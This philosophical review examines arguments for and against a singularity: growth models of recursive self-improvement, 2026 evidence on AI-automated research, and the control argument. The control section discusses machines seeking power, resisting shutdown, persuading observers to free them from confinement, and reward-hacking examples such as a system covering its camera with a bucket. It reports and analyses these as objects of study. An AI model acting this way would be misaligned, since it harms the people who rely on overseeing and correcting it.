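*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the same possibility in an economic model. The model separates the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development. It might therefore improve faster and faster at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimizing code, while its value in other work rises at an ordinary pace. A critic could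 accept this limited kind of intelligence explosion and still deny that human affairs would change radically.

### When growth runs away

Most of the serious objections are to the amplification premise. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, it can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

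But returns might diminish. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. There would still be an endless series of ever more intelligent machines, as Good predicted, but none would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original makers.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the improvements from one generation to the next might shrink. Chalmers correctly replied that he had defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules this out, but the dispute then becomes whether such generations will exist. Chalmers accepted that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

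A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much Good's argument depends on the assumption that each gain in ability produces a proportionate gain in the next generation. The teacher's parallel argument defines a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers thought it likely to fail because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and because human brains can only learn so much. Advocates of the intelligence explosion have to show that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

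A simple growth model makes the disagreement more precise. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI systems, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = k·I^r

where k sets the initial pace and r measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. If I is 1 at the start, the solution is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − r)·k·t]^(1/(1 − r))

unless r is exactly 1, in which case it is I(t) = e^(kt). The table shows the results when k is 0.1 a year.

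| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

When r is 0.5, intelligence keeps growing, but the growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent by year 20. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 1.5, growth accelerates until the formula reaches infinity at year 20. Nothing physical can become infinite, so some limit would stop the real process before then. The dispute over the amplification premise is therefore largely about whether r is above 1 and how far the physical limits are above the human level.

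An r below 1 could greatly delay superintelligence but would not rule it out. In this example, a hundredfold increase takes 18 years if r is 1.5, 46 years if r is 1, and 180 years if r is 0.5. Exponential growth is fast enough for Chalmers's "within decades", so he does not need the runaway growth that many of his critics attack.

The value of r is also hard to discover early on, because the three columns differ by less than 15 per cent after five years. Fast progress does not prove that r is high either, since a higher k makes everything happen sooner without changing whether growth accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction using a related model, in which AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate and can be rapid without being self-amplifying.

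The growth model assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. Toby Ord questions this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. When r is 1.5 in the example above, the first doubling of intelligence takes nearly six years, the tenth takes three months and the twentieth takes about three days. If it takes several weeks to train and test a new AI system, growth cannot follow that curve to infinity. But it could still be faster than exponential, since some kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, which Ord also describes, never become infinite.

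### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

The philosopher Thorstad makes the fullest case against the amplification premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude, and gives five reasons for doubt.

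He first argues that the claim that growth of this kind will happen is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that AI's rapid improvement today isn't enough. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

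The burden on advocates depends on what they claim. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for what most authors mean by an intelligence explosion, though it would be fast enough for Chalmers. The burden is much heavier for Bostrom, who thought superintelligence would most likely emerge within minutes, days or months of machines reaching the human level.

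Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept the power of computer chips doubling about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers would not solve the problem, because the easy discoveries would still run out.

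The chip example supports Thorstad less than it appears to. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout that period, it rose about three-million-fold, while the effort needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. Eighteen is roughly the fifth root of three million. If chips could do the research that improves chips, and their research output grew only as the fifth root of their power, they would supply the extra effort themselves and the doublings could continue at the same pace. If their output grew faster, progress would accelerate. AI researchers might therefore outpace the growing difficulty of research, and Thorstad acknowledges that his point concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research machines could supply. The arithmetic assumes that machines could replace every input to chip research, including the laboratories.

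His objection about bottlenecks applies to that assumption. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. New hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and nobody should expect all of them to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck could produce a spurt of growth that then fades. Suppose an AI system needs two kinds of algorithm and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will be fast until that kind takes almost no compute to run, and then it will depend on the other kind. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

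Thorstad says one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. That claim seems too strong. Research that ran ten times as fast would fit a century's progress into a decade, and people or machines might remove the bottleneck in that time. But he is right that we can infer little about the speed of the whole process from its fastest part.

He also uses computer chips to support his objection from physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, dense circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection in 2005. He agreed that every particular technology eventually reaches its limits, but argued that another then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He also argued that the ultimate physical limits on computing lie far beyond the human brain.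 This second argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks physics forbids AI++. The first is much weaker, because it extrapolates from a few past cases to the claim that a new technology will always arrive on time. Physical limits may therefore slow progress toward superintelligence even if they are too distant to prevent it.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

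This objection depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the Elo system for rating chess and Go players, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are too vague to determine whether the odds or the rating is the better measure.

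Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure on which AI has improved exponentially. The research organization METR has since supplied one. It tracks how long a human would need for the software tasks that an AI system can complete half of the time. Favaro and Clark report that this time rose from about four minutes for a Claude model in March 2024 to twelve hours for another Claude model two years later, and that it now doubles about every four months.

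The new measure meets Thorstad's challenge but does not refute his objection. Task length that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms have made each unit of it three times as effective each year, for a combined growth of twelve- to fifteenfold. These estimates are uncertain, especially for the period since 2024. If they are roughly right, task length has grown exponentially, but more slowly than the inputs.

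### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then examines the positive case for an explosion. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. He considered the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet it was the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad makes two replies, and both seem right. First, this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many generations of machines. Second, many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability and not intelligence.

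Chalmers also argued that even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people in any other way, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thought it would be close to AI++. This argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis, but it requires an enormous amount of computing power and works better for mathematics than for research that has to wait for physical experiments.

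Bostrom argued that machine intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, r is 1 in the growth model above. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumed that improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises, which makes r 2. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

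Bostrom based this supposition on the history of computing, assuming that the capacity of systems had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the doubling was in hardware, not intelligence, and that improvement became harder, so that a doubling eventually took eighteen times as much research as it once had. Some of Bostrom's other reasons describe plausible but limited gains. For example, a machine could read the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom gave no evidence for others, such as the possibility that one clever programming insight would produce superintelligence.

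Thorstad's criticism shows that these arguments do not establish an r above 1, but it does not show that r is below 1. He concludes only that nobody should put much confidence in the singularity at present. His evidence is mostly about human research on drugs, crops and computer chips, so it leaves open what will happen when AI systems do a large share of AI research.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do enough of that research for people to begin measuring the effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing hardware stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, which is the same as saying that r is above 1 when the growth model describes algorithms. They show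 that it depends on three factors, whose product must be greater than 1:

1. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
2. how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
3. how much better algorithms add to AI's capabilities.

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled. They put the third at about 6.5, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results on many tests into one score. For the product to reach the threshold of 1, the second factor must be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure appears to be around 9 per cent, based on the gains engineers have reported since AI coding agents arrived. The product is therefore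 about 0.6, so AI research has not yet reached the threshold, although they think the feedback is getting stronger.

This is the most direct evidence against an explosion already being under way, but it is fragile. Of the several estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the highest is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the first factor rises to about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. On the other hand, the 9 per cent relies on what engineers say about their own productivity, and Favaro and Clark cite METR research finding that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. One plausible correction could change whether the estimated gain exceeds the required one, so neither side of the debate can rely much on the comparison.

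Two of the economists made a similar admission in a note for METR (2026). They wrote that shortages of data, computing power or experiments might make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The acceleration could also sustain itself without stronger feedback from research, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, which produces more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower, but it adds to the total feedback.

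In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

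Choosing the problem may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest the next step. Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. The best model from five months earlier scored 51 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the human had made a strong choice, Claude rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

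Bottlenecks like those Thorstad described have already appeared. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human reviewers now struggle to keep up. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Even if that estimate was right, research as a whole might not have become four times as fast, because it also depends on review, computing power and the choice of what to study.

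Favaro and Clark argue that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because most advances in AI come from trying many small improvements and people would be free to direct far more of this work. This does not follow, because the extra work could produce only a one-time gain. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the gain then stops, progress becomes faster but does not keep accelerating. In the growth model, k rises but r does not. For r to exceed 1, each better model has to add enough further speed to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Knowing how much AI companies spend on running their own models for research would help settle whether this is happening, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it.

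## Arguments that the singularity should not happen

The best-known objection to the singularity is that people would lose control of the machines they made. This critique is conditional, because it would no longer apply if someone showed how to keep control.

1. A superintelligence would have great power over the world.
2. Its goals need not be good.
3. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down.
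4. Nobody knows how to give it the goals that people want it to have.

If all four premises are true, building a superintelligence would put everyone at the mercy of a machine that might have no use for them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the ideas behind the second and third premises, which he called the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Does intelligence bring power?

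A brilliant machine could still be powerless if it were confined. Chalmers examined the most thorough form of confinement, which is to create the machine inside a simulated world and watch from outside. He called this a "leakproof singularity" and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. The machine is useful only if people can observe it, and once they do, information from its world begins to affect theirs. If it can talk to them, it can offer to cure diseases and to save people who would otherwise die within days. Even if it could not talk, it might learn enough about people from human writing to behave in ways that would make its observers let it out. Its makers would therefore also have to keep information about humans from reaching it. Companies already forgo this precaution when they train today's leading models on human writing.

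Chalmers still thought confinement was worth trying with AI and AI+, because it would give people time to study the machines before connecting them to anything, but he expected it to fail against AI++. The philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that an AI might overpower humanity without being superintelligent, if it surpassed people only in a few strategically important fields.

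### Does intelligence bring goodness?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent values for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An AI could be very skilled at these and want only to count grains of sand, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions, such as a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

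Danaher describes a kind of moral cognitivist who would disagree, believing that more intelligent minds are more likely to have accurate moral beliefs and that such beliefs motivate whoever holds them. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than us should also be far more virtuous. Chalmers found a similar idea in Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and rationality rises with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view that reason does not determine what anyone values, but he was not certain.

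Some evidence supports the cognitivist. The philosopher Peter Railton takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Dung cites, observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception.

Dung answers that this evidence concerns moral understanding, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher without caring about their conclusions. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will change that goal only when doing so would produce more paperclips, which will hardly ever happen.

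People do change their deepest aims, and Dung has two replies to that. The first is that nobody gives up basic drives such as eating and breathing. This seems weak, because hunger strikers starve themselves for causes they came to value by thinking about them. The second reply is better. Engineers train most advanced AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward they specify, and a system can become very good at maximizing almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing as intended. In such systems the goal comes from the reward rather than from reasoning. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce a superintelligence's wide range of abilities.

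The mathematician Olle Häggström built a more ambitious argument on three claims in moral philosophy: there are objective moral truths, they can be known, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. The conclusion is that a superintelligence would know the moral truths and therefore be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the first claim, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the third, which philosophers call internalism.

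Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists accept that some people can give excellent ethical advice and feel no pull to follow it, but deny that these people are really judging anything to be right or wrong. Dung finds this view "not comforting", because if a machine states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that its statement was not a genuine moral judgement.

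More recent critics have attacked the orthogonality thesis on empirical grounds. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that a language model understood the ethics and human intentions in the paperclip story, and suggests that this challenges the thesis. But by Dung's distinction, testing what a system understands does not show what it would pursue. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which classical decision theory takes for granted. This objection is fair against anyone who thinks all minds have this separation, but Bostrom claims only that such minds are possible.

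Even if the cognitivist is right, we might not like the result. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if moral truths are objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow them whether or not its designers want it to. Dung concedes that such a machine might even cause our extinction if that were morally good, and he thinks we probably ought not to resist in that case.

The orthogonality thesis survives these objections, but it shows only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. Some people argue that terrible goals are likely because the space of possible minds is vast and most minds in it would oppose our values. Danaher rejects this argument because it assumes that every possible mind is equally likely to be built. Engineers do not pick minds at random, and a system that learns from human writing starts with a lot of information about what people value. Armstrong's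 *General Purpose Intelligence* likewise defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. How likely anyone is to build one with terrible goals depends on how well engineers can choose a machine's goals.

### Would it seek power?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to survive, since it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off. Giving a machine a modest goal may not prevent it from pursuing these intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made them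 correctly, provided nothing else served its goals better.

If the thesis is right, a machine's good behaviour is weak evidence that it will keep behaving well. The pi calculator might cooperate with people while this produced the most digits, then act against them once it no longer did. Bostrom allowed that a machine might not find it worthwhile to expand if it lacked technology that used few resources, or if it faced rivals of similar power.

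Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates claims of very different strength. Power may be useful for many goals even if few agents will pursue it, and agents may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The control argument requires machines that would pursue power without being held back by such concerns.

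Slight misalignment would not be enough to make a machine dangerous. Thorstad notes that a machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but no one would need to fear it. A dangerous machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example of how that could happen. Someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person to test treatments. Thorstad put the same suggestion to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He accepts that real systems pursue the wrong goals. Engineers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests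 with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and he doubts that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such mistakes.

Thorstad's test of GPT-4o is weak evidence, however. It shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but not that it cares, and Thorstad points out that a system intent on disempowering people would be unlikely to tell them. The bucket and the keys are also weak evidence for the other side, because a failure as small as neglecting a tomato does little to show that AI would end human rule.

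In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a mathematical model of an agent that always chooses what best serves its goals, and assumes that we know nothing about those goals. Suppose the agent is equally likely to prefer any of three outcomes, A, B or C. One path keeps A and B open, and the other leads only to C. The agent will take the first path two times in three, because that is how often its favourite outcome will be A or B. If one path keeps 999 outcomes open and the other, shutdown, leads to a single outcome, the agent will avoid shutdown 99.9 per cent of the time. But if one path keeps A and B open and another keeps C and D open, knowing that power is useful does not help predict the choice.

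Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all of an agent's options in a way that predicts its choices, so the convergence thesis often predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence. His result therefore supports the third premise in that case, but only for a machine whose goals we don't know. If engineers could reliably choose the goals, they could choose ones that made seizing power unattractive.

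### Can people choose its goals?

Chalmers wrote that engineers might give a machine values by programming them directly or by rewarding some actions and not others, though the second method gives them less control over the result. Either way, small omissions could be disastrous. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. A machine that valued the fulfilment of human values might fulfil them by changing what humans value. The values would also have to persist across generations of machines, and in a crisis a machine might need to create a powerful successor before it had time to get the successor's values right.

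Anissimov wanted engineers to build in empathy from the start. But in *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, part of the same magazine series, he called making such a machine friendly to humans "extremely difficult" and assumed for the article that programmers had succeeded. Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical proof that a machine and all its successors would keep benign values. Chalmers thought this was a worthwhile ideal but doubted that the first AI++ would come about that way.

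Engineers have since found that a machine can acquire a detailed grasp of human morality by training on human writing, without anyone defining morality for it. This greatly reduces the danger from a machine that follows instructions too literally, such as one that gives everyone cancer in pursuit of a cure. It does less to reduce the danger from a machine that understands human values perfectly but pursues other goals. Thorstad agrees that even current systems are hard to interpret, so people could have trouble telling whether a machine shares their values or only understands them. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

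The fourth premise is therefore plausible but may not stay true. The argument does not require certainty about any of the four. Suppose someone gives each premise a 70 per cent probability, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 24 per cent. She should think at least one premise is probably false, but she would still have an excellent reason not to build the machine yet.

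### Would life lose its meaning?

Some critics would object even if superintelligent machines did exactly what their makers intended. The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that people should refuse technologies that promise to remove basic human limits, because those limits help give our lives meaning. A runner whose parents had bought her genes for endurance could not be sure how much of finishing a marathon was her own achievement. Chalmers thought that superintelligence might make some intellectual work seem pointless, and that living as the machines' inferiors could make our lives much less significant.

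Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) replies at length. It imagines a "solved world" in which machines have eliminated both work and scarcity, and argues that human life could still be meaningful there. Häggström, who discusses the book in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), suspects that most readers will respond to its scenarios with "yuck".

Chess offers some support for Bostrom. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still enjoy the game and admire its champions. The critique is stronger for activities that people value for their results. A medical researcher who wants to find a cure may feel useless if a machine finds it first. That would be a real loss to her, but it would be wrong to leave patients ill so that she could keep looking.

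McKibben also feared that life without death would lose its meaning. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom discusses a similar view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is unfortunate but living much longer adds little. He suspects that people find it attractive because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, none of which would remain if medicine could restore youth. Even now, old people often disagree. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live past seventy, but the patients were not judging what a thousand years would be like.

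### Would our successors share our values?

To remedy inferiority, Chalmers preferred that people become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or copying them into computers. But Agar opposes this change because he thinks enhanced people would probably not share our values. Danaher replied that the new values might be better, and that the enhanced people would probably not mind the change.

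Bostrom's 2012 paper is about machines, but both sides of this dispute can draw on it. He argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve those goals if it stops caring about them. By that reasoning, Agar is right to resist, even if his successors will be content. But Bostrom also observed that people sometimes choose to change what they value. Someone who doesn't yet care much about children may decide to have a child, knowing that she will come to love the child for its own sake.

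The comparison with parenthood supports gradual enhancement better than a sudden leap. A prospective parent has seen many other people become parents and can judge whether they are better for it, but nobody has met a superintelligent human. If enhancement came in small steps, people could see how each step had affected those who took it first, and use that to check Agar's prediction.

Machines might also replace humans altogether. Chalmers thought one could argue that even this would be objectively good, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Agar's objection does not work against someone who accepts that standard. However, the standard also implies that the lives of very intelligent people are worth more than other people's, which should make anyone hesitate to adopt it.

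*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises a less familiar objection, based on the interests of the machines themselves. It argues from evolution that general intelligence may harm the beings that have it, so giving it to a machine might not benefit the machine. An optimist could answer that engineers will find a way to separate the benefits of intelligence from its dangers. The paper dismisses this as "optimism rather than argument" until somebody explains how to do it. The objection would lose much of its force if somebody did.

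### Who would hold the power?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, so a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be extremely useful to a dictator. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists "particularly repressive and long-lived dictatorships" among the catastrophes that AI might enable. On his blog dw2blog, the futurist David Wood describes an "Oligarch Control Problem" alongside the problem of controlling AI, and warns that the public will lose all leverage if it waits too long. Rulers have always needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, but a ruler with obedient machines would need far fewer of them.

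Learning to control the machines could make the concentration of power worse. The best reply is that control need not be concentrated. Several countries or companies might develop superintelligence at about the same time and limit one another's power, or laws might put it under public control. Engineers could also build machines that refuse to help anyone seize power, but these machines would need values that their owners could not override, and someone would have to choose those values.

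*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains why choosing an AI's values calls for politics as well as philosophy. If we knew for certain which moral demands were correct, that might justify imposing them on everyone. We do not have that certainty, so whoever chooses the values lacks that justification. Supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair political procedure could provide another.

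*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects to letting a wise and benevolent machine govern as a way to avoid human tyrants, because expertise alone does not give anyone the right to rule. Legitimate rulers need conditional authorization, and the conditions would become meaningless if nobody felt qualified to resist a superintelligence's judgement.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on political philosophy for other obstacles to rule by machines. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognize. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups who deliberate together outperform individual experts. Landemore's argument seems more vulnerable, because groups of humans might not outperform AI++, whereas Christiano's requirement would apply no matter how good the machine's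 decisions were.

### Has anyone the right to decide for everyone?

Häggström objects that a few people would be gambling with everybody's lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who asks a passenger, travelling with his two closest relatives, whether to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passenger refuses, as nearly anyone would. A company that builds a superintelligence without public approval is like a driver who jumps the bridge without asking.

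Häggström's minimum is the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He does not ask for unanimity, which he accepts would amount to a ban. This is a compromise, because if 70 per cent of the world agreed, about 2.5 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. Democracies impose some risks on minorities, for example by going to war, but hardly any public decision puts everyone's life at stake.

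A defender of rapid progress can reply that nobody has consented to delay either. Someone dying of cancer may not want to wait twenty years while safety researchers finish their work. This weakens any claim that delay is neutral and suggests that the sick and the old should also have a say, but it doesn't remove the case for asking people's consent.

### The case for superintelligence

Proponents of the singularity promise very large benefits. Kurzweil expects technology to overcome disease and aging. Anissimov argued that once programmers had created a friendly AI, they could run many copies of it at high speed to help give everyone at least a Western standard of living on clean power. He was less sure that human wisdom would keep up with such wealth.

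The harm of delay depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space forfeits an enormous number of worthwhile lives. But he concluded that even a very long delay would be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because humanity's future could last for billions of years. Häggström recalls that in 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

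In 2026 Bostrom set future generations aside and asked what would be best for people who are already alive. He was answering, among others, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on superintelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom wrote that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation might kill him at once, but without it he will certainly die before long.

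His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a friendly superintelligence would let them keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it now raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

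which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

Bostrom also modelled how long to delay superintelligence. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. He found that the best delay was usually no more than a few years. It was longest when safety research made fairly slow but steady progress, because very fast progress would soon make further delay unnecessary and very slow progress would make waiting pointless. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. He added that the old, the sick and the poor would generally gain most from speed, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should want superintelligence sooner.

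At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly three-quarters of 1 per cent of the people now alive. If a friendly superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A year of research that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 15 would easily justify the wait, but a year in which safety research stalled would not. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much each year of delay would improve safety, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

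Häggström argues that the model represents what people want too narrowly. He thinks most people would be appalled to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Many also care about their descendants and humanity's survival, which the average life expectancy of existing people does not measure. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic said that people would quote the surgery metaphor to support acceleration and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he did not claim this was the correct moral standpoint, but considered it one possible component of a more plausible view.

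Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's permission. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him, even if the operation was the patient's best chance. By the same reasoning, Bostrom could be right about what would most benefit people alive today, but a company would still be wrong to act on his advice without asking them.

### What would satisfy the critics?

Safety research could undermine the control argument. If engineers learned how to choose a machine's goals and verify that they had succeeded, the fourth premise would be false and most of the danger it describes would disappear. A critic who demanded absolute proof might never be satisfied, so given Bostrom's figures, she must say how much risk she would accept and how many deaths she would accept to reduce that risk.

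The same research would not persuade McKibben or Agar. Someone would have to show them that life among superintelligent beings could still be meaningful, or that the values we would lose are not worth keeping. Answering the objection about power would require laws and institutions that prevent a few people from controlling the machines.

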